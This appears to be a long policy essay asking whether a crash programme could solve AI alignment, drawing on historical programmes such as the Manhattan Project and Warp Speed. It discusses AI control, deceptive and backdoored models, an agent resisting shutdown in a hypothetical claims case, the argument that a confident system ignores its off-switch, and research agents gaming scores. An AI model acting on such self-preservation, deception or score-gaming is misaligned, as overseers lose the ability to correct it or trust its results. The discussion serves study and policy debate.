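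The techniques that companies can most easily add to their present training methods have nearly the same weaknesses, so combining them gives little protection. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because poor carry-over is the only condition in the table that threatens both. Scientist AI differs most from the rest, but Dung and Mai expect it to produce much less capable systems for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason to avoid it. They think a publicly funded programme could more easily accept that limitation. By this reasoning, the Canadian and German money for LawZero adds more variety than the same sum spent on another kind of feedback.

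These are two researchers' theoretical judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory. A yes-or-no table also hides large differences in how likely each failure is. The main evidence that debate can expose a deceptive system, for example, is a mathematical result that assumes idealised conditions.

### The map of live research

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), published by the consultancy Arb Research, sorts about 800 links into research agendas, each with its own account of the problem and its own method. The largest agenda, which the review calls iterative alignment, involves training a model, looking at how it behaves and training it again. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on it full-time, mostly in companies.

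The reviewers also listed this agenda's assumptions: models do not seem very dangerous, progress is smooth, models learn roughly human concepts, a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and training for what people want will also remove what they do not want. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives the same list in *Inference-time* (2025), its entry on steering a model's internal activity while it runs, and in *Inoculation prompting* (2025), its entry on asking for mild misbehaviour in training so that the model does not learn to misbehave in general. By the reviewers' account, these seemingly separate methods would fail together if models could deceive easily.

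AI control research starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that a model is already trying to subvert its safeguards, and looks for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Control could still work if iterative alignment fails because models turn out to be deceptive, so pursuing both hedges against that failure. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a partial hedge, because it can catch a deceptive model only if the model keeps writing down what it is thinking.

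Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also matches agendas to 13 core problems of alignment in *Orthodox Problems* (2025). Three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches: goals that carry over badly to new situations (29 agendas), a superintelligence fooling its supervisors (26), and the difficulty of specifying human values (24). Three agendas address the danger that somebody else will release an unsafe superintelligence first. None addresses the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complicated for people to check. By contrast, Conant had several routes to each material the bomb might use.

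The reviewers warn that they are not specialists and spent about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio, Judd Rosenblatt's company, found that the titles listed for the company's research did not exist. The reviewers also seem to have written one list of assumptions and attached it to several entries, so the researchers might describe their work differently. The counts are therefore a rough guide to where people are working, but poor evidence of what would happen if an assumption failed.

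### What can be combined

A company can apply several alignment methods to one model in sequence, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model on feedback, examining its internal workings and then monitoring it in use. Dung and Mai note that feedback methods and interpretability fit easily into today's training, while debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its skills and its values together. Scientist AI requires a new model design, but it might still serve as a guard that checks what an ordinary model does.

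Anthropic has described a plan in which its staff would use several independent checks for signs of misalignment, trace the likely cause, rewind the last stage of a model's training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment seemed out of reach. They would keep monitoring the model after its release.

Such a chain differs from the one at Oak Ridge, where engineers could measure the uranium's enrichment, and the 23% material leaving one plant was exactly what the next plant needed. Nobody has a comparable unit for how aligned a model is, so nobody can tell how much each stage contributed. A later stage can also undo an earlier one, as emergent misalignment shows. And a model that fooled one check by recognising that it was being tested might fool the others too.

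### Automated researchers on ten known failures

Alignment work is much easier to run in parallel when researchers can score it. The clearest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), by a team at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley. The team had AI agents research ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

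Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure at the same time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it and received a score. It then posted the result where the other agents could read it. For every test, the score used the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

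The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. The geometric mean fell to zero if any test showed no improvement, so good results elsewhere could not make up for that test as they could in an ordinary average. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best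 of roughly 150 attempts.

In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and excluded those attempts from the results.

The experiment fits Nelson's conditions very well. A trial took half an hour on one processor, and the score reduced the uncertainty immediately. But the agents hedged little. They usually settled on one method for each failure, taken from the best-known research. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own truthful answers. Groups that tried a wider range of ideas did no better. A quick, reliable score can replace variety, because a bad idea takes only half an hour to test.

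Without such a score, the same habit becomes a weakness. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and read the same survey of past research, and the same model checked their code for cheating, so a blind spot in it could affect every stage of the work. If AI companies hand many different alignment agendas to one model, the agendas will all assume that the model is a competent and honest researcher, an assumption they do not share now.

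Chen and colleagues limited their claims to failures that somebody can already measure. They say the agents would have no target if a failure were new, or had been too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Dangerous behaviour that appears only after days of work would also take much longer to study. They cite a warning by Geoffrey Irving and others that automated research is riskier where people cannot judge the results well, because mistakes go unnoticed. A crash programme could buy many agents to work on failures like those in this experiment, but it would still need people to identify new ones.

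### Measuring shared failures

Researchers could test how much protection a set of alignment methods gives by planting many different flaws in a group of models, as in a blind audit, then applying each method separately and recording which flaws survive. If each of two methods missed 10% of the flaws and their failures were independent, only about 1% would survive both. If 8% survived both, the second method would add little. Researchers should repeat the tests on stronger models, since methods that fail on different flaws today might fail on the same ones once models are deceptive enough to defeat all of them.

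A funder could ask every applicant which assumption, if false, would make the work useless. Grouping the answers would show how much of the funder's money depended on each assumption, and whether any of the work would still be useful if the most common one were false.

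## Who would decide what counts as alignment

Someone has to decide which proposals count as alignment work before a funder can compare them. In a central programme, one office would do this for everyone. It would choose a definition of alignment, decide what evidence counts as progress, and judge which lines of work had failed. Leslie Groves never had to define his goal, because everyone on the Manhattan Project meant the same thing by a bomb. If Friederich and Dung are right that alignment may not be mainly a technical problem, the office would be making political choices as well as scientific ones.

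### Four definitions and one insurance claim

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI agent to process claims and tells it to reject every first request for an expensive drug, because many patients will not appeal. This is legal, but the agent can see from the medical records that some patients will go without a drug they need.

If alignment means doing what the operator intends, the agent should reject the claims. If it means doing what is morally right, the agent should probably approve them or refuse the job. If the agent starts approving them and the insurer tells its staff to switch it off and retrain it, an agent sure of its moral judgement would have a reason to resist. Some researchers care most about corrigibility, meaning that an AI system stays correctable, and would count that resistance as a serious failure even if the agent was right about the drug.

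Others think alignment means serving many parties whose values conflict. Here the patients, the insurer and the customers who pay the premiums all have a stake, and the agent would need some accepted way of weighing their interests. Each definition would lead a programme to hire different people:

| Definition of alignment | What the agent should do | Work a programme would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the operator intends | Reject the claims | Better rewards, and ways to infer what a person wants from vague instructions |
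| Doing what is morally right | Approve the claims or refuse the job | Moral philosophy, and methods for teaching a system moral concepts |
| Staying correctable | Let the staff switch it off and retrain it | Shutdown mechanisms, and the mathematics of when a system should defer |
| Serving parties in conflict | Follow a rule the parties accept | Voting theory, law and public consultation |

People who use the word "alignment" disagree on what it means. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates "aimability", the ability to point a system at a goal, from "goalcraft", the choice of goal. Its writer had recently asked Twitter users which of the two "alignment" meant, and they split fairly evenly. Twitter polls are poor evidence, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also found in 2025 that researchers' definitions conflict.

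The choice of what counts as alignment affects what researchers notice. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, argues that the term creates bias as well as confusion. A commenter on the essay, particlemania, gives the example of people who mainly want to protect human agency. They tend to study how people and AI systems interact, and may neglect goals that emerge inside the systems, even though such goals could ruin their project.

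Even a single term, such as "corrigible", can be disputed. In the comments on Nate Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, one reader wrote that nature offers no examples of corrigible systems and that attempts to formalise even a simple version keep failing. Another replied that calculators and desktop computers are corrigible, and that a well-trained dog mostly is. The second reader was less sure about powerful organisations such as Google, which might mislead shareholders who tried to close it down but would be unlikely to murder them. A programme should fund basic mathematics if corrigibility is rare and strange, but ordinary engineering may be enough if it is common.

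In practice, most research uses something close to the operator's definition. According to the 2025 Singapore document, scientists do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so they study whether a system behaves as intended. A central office under pressure to show results would probably come to do the same, because it could measure behaviour but not goals or values.

### Vannevar Bush and the excited physicists

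The official in charge would also have to judge people who knew far more about the field. Vannevar Bush had this problem with the atomic bomb, even though he was an engineer and inventor. Leo Szilard and other physicists kept insisting that the work was urgent, while the government put off even small expenses and ordered one review after another. But the people telling Bush that a bomb mattered also wanted him to pay for their research, and fission was so new that he had few neutral experts to ask.

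Bush insisted on adding engineers to the review committee, apparently hoping for practical estimates. Arthur Compton asked them how long a bomb would take and what it would cost. He recalled that "with one accord they refused" because they did not have enough data. Compton then suggested three to five years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected.

Gosling's official history supports the outline of this story, but Bush was not responsible for the delays before he took charge. The MAUD report also gave him an outside opinion from people who were not seeking contracts from him. Compton guessed the time well, but the bomb cost several times what he had suggested.

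Bush could learn a lot before he committed much money. The physicists knew from Fermi's small graphite stack how far k, the neutron ratio, still had to rise, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants only after the Chicago pile had worked.

An alignment director could order some experiments like one Dung describes from 2024, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. They then tried three standard kinds of safety training, and the hidden behaviour sometimes survived all three combined. An official who had heard that such training removes bad behaviour would have learned from some training runs not to rely on it.

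The director could not determine by experiment whether the insurer's agent ought to reject the claims. Experiments can settle some disputes about alignment, but only among people who define it the same way. Unlike Bush's physicists, who disagreed only about the answer, alignment researchers also disagree about what question they are trying to answer.

### Proposals that nobody can agree to reject

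Soares doubts that officials could tell sound proposals from unsound ones. He imagines that the world has somehow halted progress on AI capabilities and that officials must decide who may continue. One company tells them that its AI rarely uses bad words, and another that its AI is submissive. A third plans to arrange many AIs in a bureaucracy that will solve alignment, and a fourth has set up incentives for AIs to report one another. Soares thinks that nobody understands these systems well enough and that no applicant would say so. The people who want to go ahead have money and status, and an official who cannot say what knowledge is missing will find it hard to keep refusing them.

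He was writing about permission to build stronger systems, where a mistake could be far worse than a wasted research grant. His argument therefore matters more for a programme like Samuel Hammond's, which would train powerful models itself, than for one that only funds studies, though the second kind would still have trouble knowing which research to drop.

Specialists have the same trouble. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed that an AI system should remain uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose the system thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 40% chance of costing the user 10. The average results are:

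- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Shutting down: 0
- Letting the user decide, if the user blocks the action whenever it would do harm: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

"The Off-Switch Game," a paper Stuart Russell co-wrote, describes an AI system that leaves its off-switch alone because it is unsure whether its action is good and does best by letting the user decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others object that this reason weakens as the system learns. Once the system is certain that an action is good, acting is worth, say, 10 points, and waiting for the user is worth the same only if the user never blocks good actions. If the user sometimes blocks them by mistake, the system does better to ignore the switch. The critics think this refutes the proposal, but Russell apparently does not. A director deciding whether to keep funding the proposal would find respected experts on both sides, and asking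 another would not settle the matter.

### Values in the measurements

A public body could define alignment and leave scientists to measure progress towards it, but Dung argues that value judgements would still enter through the measurements. Many findings in the field are what he calls mixed claims, factual statements in which one of the terms contains a value judgement, such as "This training makes a model more helpful." Researchers often measure helpfulness by asking paid raters which of two answers they prefer. But raters may underrate long, careful answers because these take effort to read. Anyone who believes this will conclude that the training worked less well than the researchers thought, and perhaps that alignment is harder.

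Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Wrongly calling a system aligned may do much more harm than wrongly calling it misaligned, so a careful researcher should demand more evidence before calling it aligned. How much more depends on how bad each mistake would be, which researchers cannot determine from statistics.

Dung found that none of the abstracts of the experimental studies he discusses labelled any assumption as ethical. He examined only a handful of studies, and says a full literature review would be needed to know how common this is. His remedies include stating results conditionally, as in "if helpfulness is what raters prefer, this method increases it". He also suggests citizens' panels, in which a representative group hears from experts and discusses which assumptions are acceptable. The panels would inform researchers without binding them. A central office could run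 such panels more easily than scattered grant-holders, but only if it gave up much of the secrecy that let Groves avoid public argument.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI has already tried to set one agenda for the hardest part of the problem. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a new team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, meant to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made.

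OpenAI made the choices a government office would face. It defined the goal as getting systems much smarter than people to follow human intent, and called this "fundamentally a machine learning problem". Its main plan was to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was aligned, and then run it at a very large scale. The checks would include automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. In a footnote, OpenAI added that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved, which left the final judgment to people who disagree about what alignment means.

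The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy told reporters that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety, according to the South China Morning Post. A commenter on *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* thought it 70% likely that AI companies were wrong to treat alignment purely as a machine learning problem.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. One of them said nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra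 computing. OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

In December 2023 the team published research finding that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's judgements could, under some conditions, outperform the weaker one. After the resignations brought a change of leadership, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a shift in the agenda from theories about future systems to testing models in development.

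The four-year plan would have run until July 2027, so this episode is little evidence of whether it was scientifically sound. It does show that a director needs to control the budget as well as the agenda. Groves had the White House behind him, whereas the Superalignment team had to ask for computers every quarter from managers who also had products to launch. A public programme with its own data centres would avoid that conflict, but its director could still lose political support.

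### Agreeing on priorities without a director

The Singapore meetings show how much participants can agree on when nobody controls the funding. A small committee drafted the 2025 document and sent it to all the participants, who commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The drafters handled the problem of definitions by stating how they used each term, without claiming that their usage was better.

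*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the earlier consensus after a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. It kept the three original areas of risk assessment, development and control, and added a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a year of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The participants, drawn from rival companies and countries, changed their priorities in response to events without a manager ordering them to.

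The agreement has limits. Both versions recommend research on assistance games, the family of methods that includes Russell's proposal, and Russell sat on the committee for both. The 2026 text adds that researchers do not know how to define a person's true goals when preferences change or are incomplete, but does not try to settle the dispute over the off-switch. Bengio and colleagues also call people's disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". They suggest procedures such as voting, and warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for balancing opinions distract from bias and unequal power. Agreeing on a list is probably easier when adding one person's topic takes no money from another's, whereas a director with a fixed budget would have to cut some of the topics.

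### Paying people to disagree

A director could reply that the office can start spending before it settles these arguments. It could fund groups with rival definitions, pay each to look for flaws in the others' work, and reserve some money for proposals that most reviewers reject. Unlike teams taking different routes to one goal, these groups would disagree about the goal itself. Soares thought officials might cope, with difficulty, if several teams had proved they understood today's systems but held competing theories about what would happen as those systems grew.

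Paying people to disagree works best when evidence can settle the question, as it did for the hidden triggers. No laboratory result would decide the insurer's case, so the director would have to pass that kind of question to a legislature, a court or a citizens' panel. The office would still choose whom to invite, and someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence may never apply for a grant to align it.

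Before giving officials billions to spend, governments could test whether they can judge alignment proposals. Researchers could collect old proposals whose methods have since been tested in experiments, remove the names and results, and ask funding panels to rank them. If the panels did no better than chance, Soares's worry would be well founded, at least for officials without better advice. Giving the same proposals to panels that favour different definitions of alignment would show how much the rankings depended on who was judging.

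If the rival groups also published forecasts about new models, outsiders could check after a few rounds whether funding had moved away from groups whose forecasts failed, including any the director had favoured.

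## Crash programmes on mature and on immature science

Advocates and critics of a crash programme on alignment both argue mostly from one success, the Manhattan Project. Governments have since run other crash programmes, some on problems scientists already understood and some on problems they did not. Comparing these programmes gives a better idea of what money and urgency can do in each situation.

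### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, the US Departments of Defense and of Health and Human Services announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed for 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Developing a vaccine typically takes a decade or more, according to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*. Critics pointed out that nobody had ever discovered, tested, manufactured and approved a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years, as BioCentury later recalled. The first Americans outside a trial received a Covid-19 vaccine on December 14, 2020.

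Officials at Operation Warp Speed started with more than 70 possible vaccines. They planned to develop eight vaccines in parallel, two on each of four platforms, which are general methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt to new diseases. Moncef Slaoui, the operation's chief adviser, and Matthew Hepburn, its director of vaccines, explained this strategy in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020), in a passage reprinted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*.

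The government announced support for six vaccines on three platforms. All six taught the immune system to recognise the spike, a protein the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. Vaccines made with messenger RNA (mRNA) give cells temporary instructions for making the spike. Viral-vector vaccines carry the instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike itself. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, two of these platforms had never produced a licensed vaccine.

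The selection criteria ruled out ideas that were merely promising. A vaccine needed strong results from animals or early human trials and a realistic chance of entering large trials between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. Each company's first production contract was for 100 million doses:

| Company | Platform | Value of contract | Payment | Status in late March 2021 |
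|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | On authorisation and delivery | Authorised December 11 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | As it met milestones | Authorised December 18 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | As it met milestones | Authorised February 27 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | As it met milestones | First large-trial results, no US request |
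| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | As it met milestones | British trial results, no US request |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | As it met milestones | Still in mid-stage trials |

The first two vaccines both used mRNA. The protein platform, which makers of hepatitis B vaccines had used for decades, delivered a vaccine last, so a manager who backed only the proven method would have waited longest.

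Companies began making doses on a large scale while the trials were still running, and the government agreed to bear much of the risk that a failed trial would make those doses worthless. Groves took a similar risk when he ordered plants before Fermi's reactor had run. The contracts limited the government's losses in different ways, as GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) explains. Pfizer took no public money for development and would be paid only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, allowed its vaccine. Moderna received $430 million for development before its production contract, which added $3 a dose if the vaccine won authorisation by the end of January 2021. All five companies that took development money, including Moderna, also let officials into their factories to watch for problems.

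The companies saved more time by overlapping their trials. One spent three weeks reviewing its mid-stage results before preparing its large trial, instead of the usual six months. Several relied on safety data from earlier vaccines on the same platform. Another skipped the search for the smallest dose that worked and chose one that was likely to be strong enough, accepting that it might waste material. But every company tested its vaccine on a small group of people before giving it to thousands. In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci reports that Slaoui compared the work to driving a racing car within its safety limits and said his team had decided which steps to speed up and which to leave alone.

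Everyone knew in advance what would count as success. In June 2020 the FDA said it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, with a margin of error that ruled out anything below 30%. Efficacy compares how often vaccinated people fall ill with how often people who received a dummy injection do:

efficacy = 1 − (illness rate among the vaccinated ÷ illness rate in the dummy group)

Pfizer gave the vaccine to about half of its more than 40,000 volunteers. Eight people in the vaccinated group fell ill, compared with 162 in the other group, so efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or about 95%. Moderna's result was almost as high. Unlike an AI model, a virus can't recognise a trial and behave differently. But it can mutate, and the vaccines were less effective at preventing infection with later variants.

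The science finished ahead of the manufacturing. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged about ten times too high. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what was due by the end of March. GAO found that one factory waited up to twelve weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The government lent manufacturers 16 military staff to check quality until the companies could hire their own.

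By mid-March 2021 the departments had committed at least $20 billion. One modelling study estimates that Covid vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. Warp Speed was not responsible for all of that reduction, because other countries also developed vaccines and Pfizer might have gone ahead without an American order. The operation still shows that a government can cut years of work to months when developers already have something to test.

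### The science Warp Speed inherited

*The NIH-Moderna Vaccine*, which argues that a private company profited from public science, traces three features of Moderna's vaccine to work Moderna did not do alone: the design of the spike protein, the chemical changes that keep mRNA from breaking down, and the tiny fat particles that carry it into cells.

The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, so a vaccine has to show the immune system the earlier shape. Researchers had solved a similar problem in 2013 for RSV, a common lung virus. In 2017 a team published a way to hold the MERS coronavirus's spike in its original shape by replacing two of its amino acids. When Chinese authorities shared the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, scientists compared it with those of related viruses and made the same two replacements.

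Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) finalised the sequence for their vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received it 63 days after that, on March 16, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The same paper calls Warp Speed a Manhattan Project-style effort. Researchers could move that quickly because others had spent decades learning to stabilise mRNA and engineer the fat particles. Those earlier researchers had already tried an mRNA influenza vaccine in people in 2015, according to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*.

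Even before Warp Speed existed, some experts saw that the science was ready. In March 2020, Lurie, Saville and colleagues wrote in *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* that basic understanding in fields such as genomics was growing explosively. They also recalled that companies had produced a vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic fairly quickly, largely because influenza vaccine technology was already well developed.

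The early research cost far less than the crash programmes that followed. The US government invested at least $31.9 billion in mRNA Covid vaccines, according to *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*. Only $337 million of that, about 1%, came before the pandemic, while $29.2 billion went to buying doses. The 1% understates the cost of the science, because the study counted only grants directly related to these vaccines. Physicists had likewise worked out fission on small budgets.

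### Apollo

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth the month before. Newton had published the laws that govern a spacecraft's path in 1687, and engineers had known since 1903 how to calculate the fuel a rocket needs:

mass at launch ÷ mass after burning the fuel = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

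A rocket that has to reach twice the speed of its exhaust must weigh about 7.4 times as much at launch as when its fuel is gone. Apollo's engineers still faced hard problems, and a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. But the engineers could name what they did not know and check it separately. For example, some scientists feared that a spacecraft would sink into deep dust on the Moon, so NASA landed an uncrewed probe there in 1966. Two astronauts landed in July 1969, after the United States had spent most of the programme's roughly $25 billion.

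### The War on Cancer

Campaigners took the Moon landing as proof that money and will could also cure cancer. In December 1969 they made this case to President Nixon in newspaper advertisements, and some hoped for a cure by the 200th birthday of the United States in 1976. Nixon said in January 1971 that cancer deserved the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971.

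Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, warned that an all-out effort against cancer at that point would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity. Scientists did not know what turned a normal cell cancerous. Many suspected viruses, and the government had funded a large search for human cancer viruses since 1964.

In 1976, the year by which campaigners had hoped for a cure, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues found that a cancer-causing gene carried by a chicken virus had come from the chickens' own cells. The finding changed the field. Healthy cells, including human ones, contain genes that can cause cancer when damaged. Scientists also came to see cancer as a large family of diseases that need different treatments. A manager in 1971 could not have divided up the work, because scientists had the wrong list of problems to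 solve.

The money produced useful results. James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy, puts the cost since 1971 at $500 billion or more and calls the return substantial. Researchers used the new knowledge to develop imatinib, a drug approved in 2001 that blocks the faulty protein behind one type of leukaemia. Cancer death rates kept rising until 1991 but have since fallen by about a third, and *Optimizing NIH 2025* (2025) gives much of the credit to research funded by the NIH. Another large part of the fall came from people giving up smoking, which scientists had linked to lung cancer well before 1971. Nobody can tell how much of the progress would have come anyway with ordinary growth in research budgets.

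Even so, President Obama proposed another drive to end cancer in 2016. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds that his proposal echoed Nixon's in many respects.

### The HIV vaccine

The search for cancer viruses did help in one unforeseen emergency. Laboratories that had learned to grow and detect a rare class of viruses could identify HIV within about three years of the first reports of AIDS. On April 23, 1984, Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. People often misremember this as a promise of a finished vaccine.

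Heckler had some reason for confidence. Vaccines had nearly eliminated polio from the United States, and the FDA had licensed one against hepatitis B in 1981. But HIV inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, where the immune system can't detect them, and it mutates so quickly that a single patient carries many versions. Doctors in 1984 also knew of nobody who had cleared HIV, whereas most people who caught Covid recovered, which showed that the immune system could defeat that virus.

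The first American trial of an HIV vaccine in people began in 1987. A large trial stopped in 2007 after the vaccine failed, and the vaccine may have made infection more likely among some of the men who received it. The best result came from Thailand in 2009, when a combination of two vaccines was about 31% effective, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero. That result would not have met the FDA's standard for Covid vaccines. More than forty years after Heckler's announcement, no regulator has licensed an HIV vaccine.

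A good test would not be enough for a crash programme on alignment. Researchers could test HIV vaccines in much the same way as Covid vaccines, by counting infections in two groups. They could see clearly that the HIV vaccines had failed, but they still did not know how to make one that worked.

Again, the spending produced unplanned advances. Knowledge of how HIV copies itself led to the drug combinations that made the infection manageable from 1996. In 1997 President Clinton, invoking Kennedy, set a new ten-year goal for an HIV vaccine, and the NIH created a Vaccine Research Center to pursue it. The centre missed the goal, but its scientists helped to work out how to stabilise an RSV protein and then the coronavirus spike protein.

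### What the cases have in common

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots*, published in July 2026, argues that an ambitious programme needs a clear "what" and a clear "how". The federation, which Manhattan Project physicists founded in 1945, drew this from an event on why some large programmes had worked and others had not. One example is Europe's Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. It ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, having advanced neuroscience but not produced the simulation. Many scientists had objected from the start that the technology did not exist.

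A similar case in AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme that the US military's research agency, DARPA, began in 1983. It spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call general AI. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed that the field was ready for a sprint.

The costs below are in the money of the time:

| Programme | Goal | What researchers knew at the start | Test of success | Cost | Result |
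|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | An atomic bomb during the war | Theory of chain reactions, with uncertain constants | An explosion | $2.2 billion | Bombs in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1961 | A person on the Moon by 1970 | Laws of motion; a person had orbited the Earth | Landing and safe return | About $25 billion | Landing in 1969 |
| War on Cancer, 1971 | A cure | Little about the cause | Death rates, but no single test | At least $500 billion since 1971 | No general cure; death rate down by about a third since 1991 |
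| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Something like general AI | Little about what it would take | No agreed test | About $1 billion | Goal not reached |
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | A vaccine ready to test in about two years | The virus, but no example of recovery | Infections in two groups | Billions | None licensed |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 | The full sequence of human DNA | What to read, but no affordable way to read it | Completeness and accuracy | $3.8 billion | Finished in 2003 |
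| Human Brain Project, 2013 | A simulated human brain | Little about how to build one | A working simulation | €1 billion | No full simulation |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | 300 million vaccine doses | The target protein and several platforms | Illness in two groups | At least $20 billion by March 2021 | Three vaccines within ten months; doses late |

Programmes reached their goals when researchers could list most of the remaining problems and test solutions one at a time. The genome project is a partial exception. Many scientists criticised it because existing methods of reading DNA were far too slow, and it succeeded by funding better methods first. A programme can therefore start without a complete method if its managers know which tool is missing, but nobody could have named the missing tool for cancer in 1971.

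These cases are few, and people chose them because their outcomes were already known. A programme's success can also make its field look mature in hindsight. In 1984, Heckler and her advisers thought they had a mature technology. Critics were right about cancer and the Human Brain Project, but other critics were wrong about the genome project and the speed of Warp Speed, so expert warnings are an unreliable guide. The Federation of American Scientists admits that evidence about such programmes is limited. It describes a 2025 method that looks for signs of coming breakthroughs in a database of biomedical papers. Researchers could try this method on alignment, although the field has far fewer papers and a much shorter history.

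How a government organises a programme also matters. The genome project's first director resigned in 1992 and his successor took nearly a year to arrive, but the work continued. The federation credits the project's clear goals and the number of institutions that had a stake in it. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a single employer and a goal that people defined differently, ended when its leaders left.

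### What a Warp Speed for alignment could buy

Alignment as a whole looks more like cancer research in 1971 than Covid vaccine development in 2020. Researchers disagree about which problems it includes, and no alignment method could meet criteria like those Slaoui and Hepburn used. But some of the work has a clear purpose and could be tested, and a government could buy that work in advance.

According to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Warp Speed's contracts resembled an advance market commitment, in which the buyer promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet if it meets a set standard. Companies then have a reason to invest their own money, and the buyer does not have to guess which of them will succeed. Pfizer's contract worked almost purely this way. Small laboratories without Pfizer's wealth would need payments along the way, as Moderna did.

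A government could start with tools that find hidden flaws in AI models. It would set the standard beforehand and have an organization that doesn't sell models run the test. Each tool would examine dozens of models, some with planted flaws and some without. If a tool caught 30 of 40 flaws, its true success rate on flaws of that kind would probably be between 60% and 86%. Anthropic's 2025 exercise with human auditors had three successes out of four, which is consistent with any rate from about 30% to 95%. A much larger trial is feasible, since training 40 small flawed models would cost far less than giving injections to 40,000 people.

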